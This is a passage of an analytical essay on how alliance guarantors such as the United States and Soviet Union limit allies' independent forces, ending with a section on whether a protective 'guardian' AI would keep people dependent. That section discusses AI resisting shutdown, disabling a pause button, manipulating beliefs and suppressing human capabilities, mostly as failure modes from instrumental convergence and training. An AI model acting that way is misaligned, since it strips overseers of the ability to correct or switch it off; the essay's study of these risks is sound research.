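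Soviet tolerance of Romania also counts somewhat against Jones. Romania adopted the doctrine that Moscow supposedly most wanted to prevent, yet the Soviet Union never invaded. Perhaps the doctrine deterred an invasion, which would support Jones. But Moscow may have held back more because Ceaușescu kept the communist party firmly in power. It had intervened in Hungary and Czechoslovakia when it thought the party was losing control, and neither country already had an independent strategy of territorial defence.

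The CIA has the stronger argument about the statute, but Jones is more persuasive about why Moscow had arranged its allies' armies so that they could not easily do without Soviet command.

### Armies that might not fight

Moscow could never be sure the allied armies would fight. Soviet planners put East European formations under Soviet fronts partly because they doubted the formations' efficiency and loyalty, but that control may have made the armies even less willing to fight. A Polish conscript had little reason to die in Denmark in a war that his own government had not chosen and might not have known about until Moscow took over its army. The command system was not the only cause, since many East Europeans resented their communist governments whoever commanded the troops.

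The alliance never fought NATO, so nobody found out how its armies would have behaved. The Polish crisis of 1980 and 1981, when the independent trade union Solidarity was challenging the government, suggests that Moscow could get what it wanted through a loyal national leader. Soviet commanders showed during the crisis that they could operate inside Poland without regard to the Polish military, but in December 1981 Jaruzelski, by then also Poland's prime minister and party leader, used Polish troops to impose martial law. The troops obeyed, though arresting unarmed trade unionists was a much easier test than fighting NATO would have been.

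By the time the Soviet Union formalised its command of the allied armies, they were already becoming less important to its planning. Johnson reports that the phrase "coalition warfare" had almost disappeared from Soviet military writing by the early 1980s. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, wanted fast offensives with advanced conventional weapons, which most allied units did not have. Eastern Europe's economies were also in trouble, and its rulers were tired.

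In the 1988 exercise Shchit-88, a Polish army served under a Soviet-dominated front, as one had in 1950. Earlier exercises had assumed a rapid advance into Western Europe, but this one started on the defensive, in a scenario that Johnson calls "essentially defeatist". He reads it as an admission that Polish troops were demoralised and that Moscow could no longer make much use of them. Another possible explanation is the defensive doctrine that the alliance officially adopted in 1987 under the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

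*The Fate of the Soviet Bloc's Military Alliance* describes the Warsaw Pact of 1985 more favourably, as robust and able to wage a large war in Europe. Both descriptions can be true if most of the strength was Soviet and the smaller armies added little that the Soviet Union trusted.

Central command also gave NATO an opportunity. Griggs recalls that a few senior Americans saw the stolen documents as an early "war-winner", because NATO might cripple the whole alliance by destroying its theatre headquarters in the first hours of a war. Planners reportedly changed their target lists as a result. Armies that could each fight alone would have been harder to paralyse, though also harder to coordinate. Some Pentagon officials wanted to publish the statute to show East Europeans what their governments had signed away, but the director of the CIA refused, to protect his source.

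### The threat to leave and the threat to invade

The United States also wanted its allies' armies under a common command, and an American led that command in both NATO and South Korea. The main difference from the Warsaw Pact was what the guarantor could do to an ally that refused. As a last resort, an American president could withdraw his troops or deny the ally the loans, fuel and weapons it needed, whereas the Soviet Union could invade, as it did in 1956 after Hungary announced that it was leaving the alliance. France faced no such threat when it left NATO's command in 1966.

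Whether a member could escape the Soviet threat depended on its geography. Albania, which bordered neither the Soviet Union nor any other Warsaw Pact member, stopped cooperating with the alliance in 1961 and formally left in 1968.

A West German or South Korean army that could fight alone would have helped protect its country if the Americans left, whereas a Polish or Czechoslovak one could have been used to resist a Soviet invasion. Moscow therefore had a more direct reason than Washington ever had to prevent its allies from building independent armies. Blankenship's theory, in which the guarantor weighs savings against influence, still explains why Moscow asked Poland for more money and troops while refusing it a say in their use. It explains less about how Moscow kept its influence, because it depends on allies fearing abandonment, and many East Europeans would have welcomed a Soviet departure.

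*The Fate of the Soviet Bloc's Military Alliance* calls the Warsaw Pact an instrument that kept orthodox communist regimes in power, and rulers such as Kádár and Jaruzelski had reason to want it for that purpose. They accepted Soviet command of their armies partly under pressure and partly because the Soviet army protected them from their own citizens. The statute on Soviet command was a bad bargain for such governments, but they did get that protection in return. Their citizens had no part in the bargain, and only a handful of officials knew the statute existed.

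The Warsaw Pact collapsed once the Soviet Union was no longer willing to use force to preserve it, which is the best evidence of how much the alliance depended on force. In 1989 Gorbachev made it known that Soviet troops would not rescue the East European regimes. All of them fell within months, and the members dissolved the pact in 1991. NATO lost its main enemy at the same time, but none of its members left.

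## How common the pattern is, and what else explains it

The American and Soviet alliances all date from the same half-century, when two nuclear powers divided much of the world between them. But guarantors had taken over their dependents' military strength long before then. Athens did so in the fifth century BC, largely because its allies volunteered to give up that strength, and the East India Company did so by treaty in southern India in the 1790s.

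### Paying for someone else's forces

After the Greeks drove back a Persian invasion, Athens formed a league of Aegean cities in 478 BC to continue the war. The Athenian historian Thucydides writes that Athens decided which cities would supply ships and which would pay money, and that the payments were first set at 460 talents. The allies governed themselves at first and made decisions in common meetings. When Naxos tried to leave, Athens besieged it and forced it back in.

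Thucydides blames the allies for their own military weakness. Most of them disliked long campaigns away from home, so they paid money instead of sending ships. Athens spent the money on its own fleet, and cities that later revolted were unprepared and inexperienced. He does not say that the Athenians planned this. Plutarch, writing some five hundred years later, attributes the plan to the Athenian commander Cimon, who accepted money or ships without crews from reluctant allies and kept Athenians rowing until the allies had become subjects. Plutarch could read works that are now lost, but he may also have inferred the plan from the outcome.

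Athens' treatment of rebels is better evidence. Thasos and Samos had their own fleets, and when they revolted and lost, Athens made both surrender their ships and pull down their walls. But Samos had kept its fleet for nearly forty years before its revolt in 440, and Chios kept its ships and stayed loyal until 412. Athens seems to have tolerated an ally's fleet as long as the ally obeyed.

Hyderabad was a large Indian state whose ruler, the Nizam, already paid for two battalions of Company troops. When the Marathas, a rival confederacy, attacked him in 1795, the Company did not help. The Nizam then enlarged a corps under French officers to some 14,000 men. Like Park Chung-hee in the 1970s, he looked for an alternative when his protector proved unreliable.

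Britain was at war with France, so the Company's governor-general, Richard Wellesley, had an obvious reason to want the French officers gone. A 1798 treaty required the Nizam to disband the whole corps and pay for six battalions of Company troops in its place. Company soldiers surrounded the corps that October and disarmed it without a battle. In a second treaty in 1800, the Nizam gave up territory to pay for a larger force and agreed not to negotiate with other states without the Company's consent. The Company promised to defend him against any attacker.

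The French threat cannot explain all of this, since the Company could have replaced the officers and let the Nizam keep the men. In 1804 Wellesley's government told its representative in Hyderabad that such treaties were meant to make Indian states too dependent to act against British power. Few guarantors have stated this aim so plainly. But the Nizam still kept other troops, and the 1800 treaty required him to send 15,000 of them to fight beside the Company in a war.

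Alliance control theory assumes that a guarantor must choose between saving money and keeping influence. Athens and the Company largely avoided that choice by taking money from their allies instead of ships and soldiers. West Germany's offset purchases gave the United States only a weak version of this option.

### What the statistical studies measure

Studies of many countries might show whether such cases are typical, but researchers can count only what governments record. They have good yearly figures for military spending and fairly good lists of nuclear programmes, but no comparable list of headquarters that an ally never built.

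Blankenship (2020), in *Protection's Price*, examined several possible influences on the military spending of American allies between 1950 and 2010. Allies tended to spend more when Congress pressed for American withdrawal. Those that shared a land border with an adversary also spent more. Allies close to an important sea passage, whom Washington could less easily abandon, spent less. The number of American troops in a country had no clear effect.

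Some of the largest increases came in East Asia. Japan's defence budget nearly tripled between 1967 and 1975, and South Korea's grew from $0.5 billion in 1965 to nearly $2 billion in 1975. American aid had once covered more than 80 per cent of the South Korean budget, but by 1975 South Korea was paying 90 per cent of it.

These results are stronger evidence for Blankenship's claim that pressure can work than for his claim that guarantors sometimes prefer not to apply it. They measure what allies spent, not what Washington asked for. They also don't distinguish spending on armies under American command from spending on independent ones. Congressional pressure was strong in the early 1970s, when the end of the Vietnam War gave allies other reasons to worry.

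Blankenship's earlier dissertation, *Promises under Pressure* (2018), examines the guarantor's own choices more directly. It uses automated text analysis to collect American statements of reassurance and study which allies received them. He argues that a guarantor reassures an ally more when the ally could plausibly leave, and in his case studies, American officials used reassurance to keep allies from seeking nuclear weapons or better relations with Moscow. A guarantor that fears losing a strong ally may therefore reassure it as well as obstruct it. Blankenship acknowledges that an ally's wish to leave may depend on how much reassurance it has received, which complicates the argument.

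In his article *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller studies whether American sanctions stop nuclear programmes, using global statistics from 1950 to 2000, a list of sanctions episodes, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He finds that since Congress made the threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s, sanctions have rarely ended a programme that was under way, but the threat has deterred countries that depend on the United States from starting one.

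Miller extended the argument in a 2018 book, *Stopping the Bomb*, which Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) review. By his count, sanctions succeeded in only three of the 22 cases in which a programme had already begun. The reviewers mostly accept that sanctions mattered, but several doubt that anyone can isolate their effect. Matthew Fuhrmann points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, so a comparison of the years before and after 1976 may attribute some of the treaty's effect to sanctions. Julia Macdonald adds that supplier countries began to coordinate their limits on nuclear exports at about the same time.

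Protection itself might also reduce an ally's interest in nuclear weapons. Bleek and Lorber (2013) tested this in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, using a statistical analysis of many countries and a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They conclude that guarantees significantly reduce the tendency to seek nuclear weapons. But Phillips argues in *Securing guarantees* that a nuclear programme can change how firmly a great power commits itself, so influence may run both ways. The overall result also doesn't show whether protected states hold back because they feel safe or because they fear losing their protection, and the guarantor would be holding them back only in the second case.

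Lanoszka's counts seem to contradict Bleek and Lorber, but differences in wealth may partly explain them. Of the thirty or so states that have considered nuclear weapons since 1945, over half were aligned with the United States, while only China, North Korea and Romania had defensive alliances with the Soviet Union. By the 1970s, five of America's fourteen NATO allies had considered the bomb, compared with one of the seven Warsaw Pact members. But America's allies included many of the world's richest industrial countries, which were better able to build a bomb whoever protected them. The Warsaw Pact figure also rests on a single case, so one more would have doubled it.

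Lanoszka relies mainly on detailed studies of West Germany, Japan and South Korea. He mainly concludes that a guarantor can prevent an ally's interest in nuclear weapons more easily than end it. Studying a few countries closely lets him follow decisions as governments made them, but not determine how often the same thing happens elsewhere.

South Korea is a case study in all four research projects, so they confirm one another less than they appear to. If historians changed their minds about why Park started and stopped his programme, part of the evidence in all four would need to be revised.

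### Threats that nobody carries out

Selection bias arises when the cases researchers can observe differ systematically from those they cannot. Miller's argument depends on this bias. Suppose 20 governments would like to build nuclear weapons. Fifteen depend heavily on a guarantor, which threatens sanctions, and 14 of those give up the idea before starting. The fifteenth doubts the threat and begins a programme. The other five governments, which have little to lose, also begin programmes. The guarantor sanctions all six, and only the dependent one stops.

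In the historical record, sanctions would appear to work in one case out of six (about 17 per cent). But sanctions and the threat of them would together have stopped 15 of the 20 programmes (75 per cent).

The guarantor's choice of targets can also distort the evidence. If it puts the most pressure on the allies most likely to defy it, those allies will look more defiant than the others even if the pressure makes each of them more obedient. If it picks easy targets, pressure will look more effective than it is. Lanoszka thinks the state of South Korea's nuclear programme made it an easy target. The finding on American troops has a similar problem, because Washington tends to station troops where the danger is greatest, and allies in danger have reason to spend more. The troops could therefore reduce allied spending while the danger raises it, leaving no visible effect.

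Successful opposition to an ally's headquarters or army would leave even less evidence. A government that expects its guarantor to object may never draw up a plan, so there will be no diplomatic cables about it. Obstruction may therefore be more common than the known quarrels suggest. But historians also have more reason to write about quarrels than about an ally that enlarges its army with its guarantor's approval.

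Almost any act of restraint by an ally can seem like a response to a threat that the guarantor never had to make. To show that the ally gave way in advance, historians need some record of its leaders discussing how the guarantor would react. West German leaders left a few such records in the late 1960s. Macdonald similarly criticizes Miller for sometimes treating a government's compliance as a sign that it believed the threat. A government may believe a threat and still defy it, or hope to keep its work secret, as Taiwan may have done.

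### Explanations that do not need a controlling guarantor

Free-riding is the simplest alternative explanation for weak dependents. It fits much of Europe's low spending after the Cold War, but Blankenship lists several facts that the usual version does not explain well. The Baltic states have spent more than their size would suggest, while Germany, the EU's largest economy, was among NATO's lower spenders relative to income. Allied spending also rose in the 1970s and fell during much of the early 1980s. A defender of the theory could reasonably reply that the Baltic states have more to gain from defence because they border Russia, but this implies that danger can matter as much as size.

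Dependents may also prefer to rely on a guarantor. Rapp-Hooper (2015), in *Absolute Alliances*, describes how West European governments formed their own defence pact in 1948 and then sought support from the United States, which had escaped the devastation of the war and had the only atomic bombs. Blankenship notes that, more recently, Poland and the Baltic states have distrusted plans for a separate European defence because they doubt that Western Europe would fight for them. For these states, the United States may be a more reliable guarantor.

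Kwon's 2025 dissertation, *Explaining Allied Military Postures*, argues that allies largely determine their own forces. An ally chooses them, and how closely to tie them to American ones, mainly according to whether it fears invasion or attack from a distance. Kwon tests this by comparing Japan with South Korea after the Cold War, and West Germany with Norway in the 1970s and 1980s. Such comparisons show why two countries under the same guarantor might build different armies. But an ally may already take account of what the guarantor will allow when it considers its choices.

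Allies can also resist a larger role because of its risks. In 2025 the Stimson Center's *Fit for Purpose?* surveyed foreign policy elites in 24 allied countries and found that they feared entrapment as well as abandonment. They were least willing to take on the roles Washington might need most. An ally may want stronger forces for its own defence and still refuse forces designed for an American war elsewhere.

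Another explanation applies only to nuclear weapons. The historian Francis Gavin calls American efforts to stop their spread "strategies of inhibition" and, in Lanoszka's summary, considers them as central to American strategy as the containment of the Soviet Union. If he is right, Washington opposed a South Korean bomb for much the same reason it opposed bombs in neutral and hostile countries, and the alliance mainly gave Washington the means to stop it.

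American policy since the mid-1960s gives this account considerable support. Andrew Coe, one of the reviewers of Miller's book, reports that he and Jane Vaynman found that from then on the United States opposed nuclear weapons for every additional state, including states only suspected of interest in them. Jayita Sarkar, another reviewer, answers that the policy had large exceptions in practice. The Johnson administration decided in 1966 to do nothing about India's nuclear ambitions, and Carter later used waivers to keep fuel going to India. Lanoszka suspects that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons was sometimes a by-product of other aims, such as keeping Korea stable while Nixon and Ford improved relations with China.

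Coe's own explanation of the policy also involves control. If the United States had let its friends acquire nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union would have let its own friends do the same. Neither superpower would have gained much advantage over the other, and both would have lost influence over the newly armed states, so they had a common interest in stopping everyone. On this account, a general wish for fewer nuclear states is partly a wish to keep influence over allies, so evidence for one motive does not rule out the other.

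### When the guarantor asked for more

Japan is the most abrupt example of a guarantor asking its dependent for more military capability. American occupation officials drafted the 1947 constitution, which renounced war and armed forces. In June 1950 John Foster Dulles, then negotiating a peace treaty, was urging Japan to rearm, and after the Korean War began General MacArthur ordered Japan to create a "police reserve" of 75,000 men. By 1953 American officials wanted Japan to have more than 300,000 ground troops, but Japanese negotiators offered 180,000.

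Prime Minister Shigeru Yoshida resisted rearmament because it was expensive and unpopular, and because he feared the Americans would want Japanese soldiers in Korea. His resistance is strong evidence that dependents sometimes choose to stay weak, but it does not show that Washington wanted an independent Japanese army. In July 1952 Yoshida privately agreed that an American would command the two countries' forces in an emergency.

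In 1969 President Nixon made a similar demand of Asian allies in general. Under what became known as the Nixon Doctrine, the United States would keep its treaties and its nuclear protection but would expect a threatened ally to supply most of the soldiers for its own defence. The policy reduced American costs and left allies dependent on nuclear protection, which was the hardest kind for them to replace. In South Korea, however, the accompanying withdrawal of American troops led the government to seek nuclear weapons. Demanding more conventional forces from an ally could therefore undermine the control that the nuclear promise was meant to preserve.

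NATO has set targets for its members throughout its history. At Lisbon in 1952 the allies aimed for 96 divisions, which they never came close to raising. In the late 1970s they agreed to increase defence spending by 3 per cent a year after inflation, and in 2014 they pledged to move towards 2 per cent of national income within a decade. At the 2025 Hague summit they agreed to reach 3.5 per cent by 2035, plus related spending.

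These targets cover money and troops, but not the ability to act without the United States. NATO tells each member which forces the alliance needs from it, so a government can meet its target with units that would be of limited use alone. Even so, a guarantor whose main aim was to keep its allies weak would not have asked for larger forces so often.

Control theory can explain these demands as responses to greater danger or tighter American budgets. But a theory that explains both demands and obstruction risks explaining anything, so it matters whether the demands came at such times. The Lisbon goals came during the Korean War, the Nixon Doctrine during an expensive war in Vietnam, and the 2014 pledge after Russia had seized Crimea. This timing fits control theory, but it would also fit a guarantor that always wanted more from its allies and complained most when it needed help.

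### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation leads one to expect something that the others do not.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction | Case that fits | Case that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The guarantor opposes a force that costs it nothing, but accepts the same force under joint command | The EU headquarters proposed at Tervuren | Rumsfeld's readiness to return wartime command to South Korea early |
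| Free-riding | The guarantor welcomes any useful addition to the ally's strength, but the ally leaves the spending to others | Low European spending after the Cold War | American opposition to the same headquarters |
| The ally's own preference | The ally refuses a capability that the guarantor offers or demands | Yoshida's resistance to rearmament | Park's missile and reprocessing projects |
| Fewer nuclear states | The guarantor opposes the bomb in allies, neutrals and enemies alike, but has no objection to independent conventional forces | American policy towards most new nuclear programmes after the mid-1960s | American tolerance of Pakistan's programme in the 1980s |

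South Korea in the 1970s offers the best comparison, because the guarantor, the ally and the enemy stayed the same while the capabilities differed. The United States encouraged South Korea to build a larger conventional army, but stopped it from building nuclear weapons, limited the range of its missiles and kept wartime command of its forces. Free-riding explains none of the restrictions. A general opposition to nuclear weapons explains the ban on them and perhaps the missile limit. A desire for control explains the combination most easily, although fear of entrapment would have produced nearly the same policy.

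The United States has opposed nuclear weapons among its dependents more consistently than any other capability. It has often resisted separate commands, but it has rarely objected to more soldiers as long as it expected to direct them in a war. The Soviet Union made much the same distinction with Poland. A search for guarantors that want their allies weak in every respect would therefore find few, even if many guarantors oppose their allies' independence.

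To count fairly how often guarantors prevent their dependents from building something of their own, a study would have to start with allies' own plans for forces, weapons and headquarters, including those the guarantor welcomed, and record how it responded to each. It would also have to include plans that officials discussed privately and dropped. None of these studies does that, so they can show only that guarantors influence what their dependents build.

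## Whether a protective AI would have reason to keep people dependent

A guardian AI is a highly capable AI system that people would entrust with protecting humanity from catastrophe. It might watch laboratories for engineered viruses, defend power grids against attack and stop other AI systems from doing serious harm. Nobody has built one, so unlike Washington and Moscow, it has no record to study. The arguments that it would keep people dependent concern its goals, training and ownership, and some are much stronger than others.

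The distinction between independent and integrated capabilities in alliances also applies to people protected by an AI guardian. People would have an independent capability if they could make a vaccine, run a power grid or switch the guardian off without its consent or help. A laboratory that worked only while the guardian unlocked its equipment would be an integrated capability. An AI has a goal, in the sense used here, if it tends to choose actions that bring about some outcome. It could have a reason to prevent human independence without resenting it or feeling anything at all.

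### Power as a means to almost any goal

In 2008 the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would share some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea, now known as instrumental convergence, in a 2012 article and his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's short version: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead".

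An AI can't protect people after they switch it off. They are less likely to switch it off if they can't manage without it, so it has some reason to keep them dependent. Blankenship's guarantors have a similar worry about an ally that has grown strong enough to leave.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) states part of this argument mathematically. It models an agent in a world with finitely many states, where each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal agent collects as much reward as possible. A state's power is, roughly, how much reward an optimal agent could collect from there, averaged over many reward functions.

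Suppose an agent can either let people shut it down, which leaves it in one state forever, or stay on and settle in any of three other states. If the four states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, shutdown gets the highest reward in only 6 of the 24 possible orders, so an optimal agent stays on in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove a general version for agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. Such an agent will avoid shutdown under most rearrangements of the rewards if staying on gives it more states to settle in than shutdown does.

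That count treats every order as equally likely, but designers do not choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that trained systems are rarely optimal. People who built a guardian would try to make it accept shutdown. If they managed to give shutdown the highest reward whenever they asked for it, the other 18 orders would not matter. The theorems are therefore stronger evidence that designers would need to make this effort than that they would fail. The theorems also concern only the agent's own options. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at others' expense, but they say that nobody yet formally understands when seeking power takes power from others.

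The philosopher Dmitri Gallow objects that randomly chosen desires bias an agent towards certain choices but do not guarantee them. The strength of the bias also depends on how one specifies the range of possible desires. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which summarises his criticism, replies that its own argument needs no such range. It argues that an agent has to persist to reach any goal, so people who can override it are a disadvantage to it whatever its goal is. But it concedes that how large a disadvantage is an open question. A small one would not give a guardian enough reason to suppress anyone if suppression were risky, or if the guardian's goal gave weight to people's freedom.

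Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, concludes that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems support a version of instrumental convergence strong enough to justify fears of existential catastrophe. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a more modest version, in which power is a convergent goal but often fails to predict behaviour, because in many situations none of an agent's options clearly offers more power than the others.

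An AI could seek power without taking it from people. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes the power to do things, which one party can gain without another losing it, from power over others. He argues that an AI might want power over people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Both reasons apply only in what he calls a Goldilocks zone, because a weak system cannot control people and a vastly superior one may have nothing to gain from their work or fear from their opposition. Even inside the zone, an AI might do better by trading with people than by forcing them, since they could fight back with the help of other AI systems.

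A guardian powerful enough to do its job might be able to leave people's capabilities alone without endangering its own position. But it would have another reason to limit those capabilities, since people might use them to harm one another.

### Human capability as a hazard

Even a guardian that doesn't seek power for itself could restrict people's capabilities because they can be dangerous, much as the United States opposed a West German bomb. A laboratory that can develop a vaccine against a new virus may also be able to make the virus more dangerous. Similarly, people who can build a replacement for the guardian can probably also build a powerful AI with no interest in protecting anyone. The guardian might need only narrow restrictions. Bales points out that an AI could stop people from threatening it by limiting access to a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do.

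However, people might need those same capabilities if the guardian failed. It could break down, fall under an enemy's control or turn out to have the wrong goal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity would have a 10 per cent chance of surviving such a failure without independent capabilities and a 60 per cent chance with them, but that keeping them adds a 1 per cent risk that people will cause a catastrophe themselves. The capabilities raise the chance of survival by 50 percentage points if the guardian fails, so the expected gain is 50 points multiplied by the chance of failure.

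| Guardian's estimate of its own chance of failure | Expected gain from keeping human capabilities | Risk added by keeping them | Policy that looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 points | 1 point | Suppress them |
| 2% | 1 point | 1 point | No difference |
| 5% | 2.5 points | 1 point | Preserve them |

A guardian that aims only to keep people alive could therefore choose either policy, depending on how reliable it thinks it is. Even if its designers gave it exactly the right goal, it might disarm everyone because it put its chance of failure at 1 per cent when the true figure was 5.

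A protective AI is quite likely to misjudge its own chance of failure. It may be unable to detect a corrupted goal or a hidden fault in itself, so its estimate would be least reliable when the danger was greatest. If it has never failed, it also has little evidence for telling whether that chance is 1 per cent or 5 per cent. But it can act sensibly without knowing the exact figure. If it gives an 80 per cent probability to a failure rate of 1 per cent and a 20 per cent probability to a rate of 10 per cent, the average is 2.8 per cent, which is enough to favour preserving human capabilities.

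A defender of suppression could answer that people may be much more dangerous than the example assumes, particularly if a few individuals could each cause a catastrophe. If human capabilities added a 5 per cent risk, the break-even point would rise from 2 to 10 per cent, and even a guardian with serious doubts about itself might suppress those capabilities.

The example also groups all human capabilities together, but a guardian could judge them separately. Suppose that food stores, simple power stations and doctors who can work without AI provide 30 of the 50 points and only 0.1 points of the risk. The break-even point for these is about 0.3 per cent, so a guardian that put its chance of failure at 1 per cent should encourage them. Laboratories that can alter viruses might provide the other 20 points and the remaining 0.9 points of risk, which gives a break-even point of 4.5 per cent. If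 the same guardian were concerned only with hazards, it would encourage the first group and discourage the second, much as the United States wanted South Korea to have a larger army but no nuclear weapons. If it discouraged the first group as well, it would have some other motive or a fault.

### Training that rewards reliance

Developers often train an AI system by scoring what it does and adjusting it to score higher. If the score rises when people return, follow the system's advice or hand over more decisions, training will favour whatever makes them rely on it, even if nobody intended this. For example, one version of a system might solve its users' problems, while another teaches them to solve the problems themselves. If users return to the first version ten times a month and to the second four times, a developer who rewards use will end up with the first.

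A guardian's developers would be more likely to score it on how few accidents and attacks occurred. Dangerous human activities would lower that score sooner or later. But the score would not include how much human capabilities help after a guardian fails, unless the guardian had failed during training. In the invented example, the developers would count the 1-point loss and none of the gain, so training would favour suppression however unreliable the guardian was. They could partly correct this by simulating failures and scoring how well people coped.

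Penalising the unwanted behaviour may not be enough. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that power-seeking often produces useful results, which people reward, so training could encourage it in discreet forms or where nobody monitors it closely. Developers might find reliance even harder to penalise, because a customer who cannot do without a service can look much like a satisfied one.

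### Owners who gain from dependence

A company or government that owned a guardian could keep people dependent on the system even if the system itself had no such tendency. A company could charge more for protection its customers could not replace. It could also keep the design secret and refuse to let anyone else run a copy, which would give it the kind of leverage an arms supplier has through spare parts and software updates. A government could threaten to withdraw protection from countries that opposed it. The government would then be a guarantor in the ordinary sense, and alliance control theory would apply to it directly.

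This explanation assumes the least about AI because it does not require the system to have goals of its own. Existing products can provide some evidence for it, as they can for the effects of training. Giving the guardian better goals would not solve the problem, because its owner could change them. Competition or public ownership might help more, although spreading a guardian's technology could itself be dangerous.

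An owner who refused to share the system could truthfully cite that danger and still profit from refusing. One way to tell these motives apart would be for an independent body to offer the owner a fair price for a working copy, which it would keep under guard and use only if the original failed. An owner worried only about misuse or lost income should be willing to negotiate, so one that rejected any such arrangement would probably also want influence over those who depend on the system.

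### Which alliance motives carry over

| Guarantor's motive | Counterpart for a guardian AI | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing nuclear spread | Limiting capabilities that could cause a catastrophe | Close |
| Selling arms | Income from people who cannot do without the guardian | Close, but the motive belongs to the owner |
| Keeping influence | Holding on to a position that helps it achieve its goal | Uncertain, since it depends on instrumental convergence |
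| Avoiding entrapment | Preventing dangers that people start and the guardian must then deal with | Partial |
| Avoiding waste | Treating human hospitals or laboratories as duplicates | Weak, because a backup is useful only if it duplicates something |

Fear of entrapment might make a guardian more restrictive than a guarantor. The United States could loosen its promise to a reckless ally and try to stay out of the ally's war. A guardian responsible for everyone could not stay out, so it would have fewer alternatives to limiting what people could do.

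A guardian might also lack the main reason guarantors have for wanting stronger dependents, which is to save money and troops. With plenty of machines and computing power, it might save almost nothing by letting people do more for themselves. It would then have little reason to strengthen them, except as insurance against its own failure or because its designers had made human independence part of its goal.

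People would have fewer options than most American allies had. If they could neither switch off a protective AI nor resist it, they would be closer to Poland's position in the Warsaw Pact. But developers have at least some influence over an AI's goals, whereas nobody designed the interests of the American or Soviet government. Most proposals for preventing dependence try to use that influence.

### An AI that is unsure what people want

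One proposal is to make an AI uncertain about what people want, so that it has a reason to let them correct it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this in 2017 with the off-switch game, in which a robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to stop it.

Suppose the robot's plan has a 60 per cent chance of bringing the person a benefit of 10 and a 40 per cent chance of causing a loss of 10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth nothing. If the person knows whether the plan is good and stops it when it is bad, waiting for the person to decide is worth 6 on average. The robot therefore does best by letting the person choose whether to switch it off.

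In this version of the game, the robot should wait only if the person is less likely than the robot to be wrong. If the person makes the wrong decision 40 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 2, no more than acting at once. If the robot is 95 per cent sure that its plan is good, waiting is worthwhile only if the person is wrong less than 5 per cent of the time. A very capable guardian might decide that people almost never meet that standard, particularly if it has kept them from learning much. As with the choice between suppression and preservation, an overconfident guardian would make the wrong decision even with a good goal.

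A guardian that wanted to learn people's wishes could ask them which capabilities to preserve. But people might disagree, as South Korea and Japan did about a South Korean nuclear bomb, and those who had never managed without a guardian might see no need to learn how. Heitzig and Potham (2026) also object, in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, that assistance games, the wider family of models in which an AI learns what a person wants, assume that the person has one true set of preferences that the AI can identify. Human goals change, and an AI may be unable to work them out from behaviour.

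### Rewarding human power

Heitzig and Potham propose that an AI should increase people's power to achieve whatever goals they might have, without trying to guess which goals they actually have. They measure power by how many goals a person could attain and how reliably. Someone who can bring about either of two outcomes with certainty has 1 bit of power, and each doubling of the number of outcomes adds a bit.

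The formula combines everyone's present and future power, giving extra weight to those who have least. On one setting, taking away a person's last choice between two outcomes outweighs any gain to three other people who started with the same choice.

They expect an AI with this objective to ask for confirmation before taking irreversible steps and to make binding commitments so that people can plan around it. It would usually let people pause it but would probably prevent them from destroying it, because people would then lose its help for good.

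By one measure, the more people depended on such an AI, the stronger its reason would be to disable its pause button. In one of Heitzig and Potham's simulations, a person has a baseline of 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it. The AI leaves the button working if the chance that the person will press it at each step is below about 1 in 11. Their approximate formula implies that if the person would lose 50 bits without the AI instead of 10, this threshold would fall to about 1 in 50.

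The measure also counts power that people have only through the AI. Suppose an AI could do things for a person, who could then attain eight outcomes with its help but only one without it. Or it could teach the person to attain four outcomes, with or without help. Doing things for the person provides 3 bits of power and teaching provides 2, so an AI that expected always to be available would choose the option that leaves the person dependent. If it allowed for its own failure, teaching would become the better choice once the chance of failure passed about 14 per cent, under the simplest settings of Heitzig and Potham's risk-averse formula.

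Heitzig and Potham recognise that discouraging dependence would take an extra adjustment. They suggest making the AI assume that at every step it has a small chance of breaking down, or of becoming corrupt and trying to reduce human power. Small chances add up over a long future, so this could make a real difference. But designers would have to choose the probability, and setting it too low would leave the preference for dependence in place.

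Their earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), also lists possible problems with this objective. An AI pursuing it might manipulate people's beliefs, sometimes refuse even to be paused, or gain power faster than individual people do. The 2026 paper gives an example of the last problem, in which an AI shares its research but only it can understand some of the findings.

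Increasing one person's power can reduce another's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studied this in simple simulated worlds where an assistant helps a user while a bystander is present. The bystander lost power in 27 to 96 per cent of the worlds, depending strongly on the assistant's objective and capability. A guardian that served one country might similarly reduce the power of that country's neighbours.

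Heitzig and Potham's formula reduces this danger by counting everyone. But they also expect their AI to be reluctant to give anyone the means to harm others. A guardian with their objective might therefore restrict some human capabilities to protect human power. It would then again face the problem of how to weigh the danger of people having those capabilities against the possibility of its own failure.

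### A duty to withdraw

Designers could also require a guardian to hand over its work as people became able to do it themselves. The guardian would then have failed if people kept relying on it for work they could do. It would have to recognise when they were ready, perhaps by checking whether a country could contain an epidemic or settle a dispute over water without its help. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom identified conditions under which communities manage shared resources well, such as clear boundaries, effective monitoring and a say for members in making the rules. A guardian could look for similar conditions in the institutions that would replace it.

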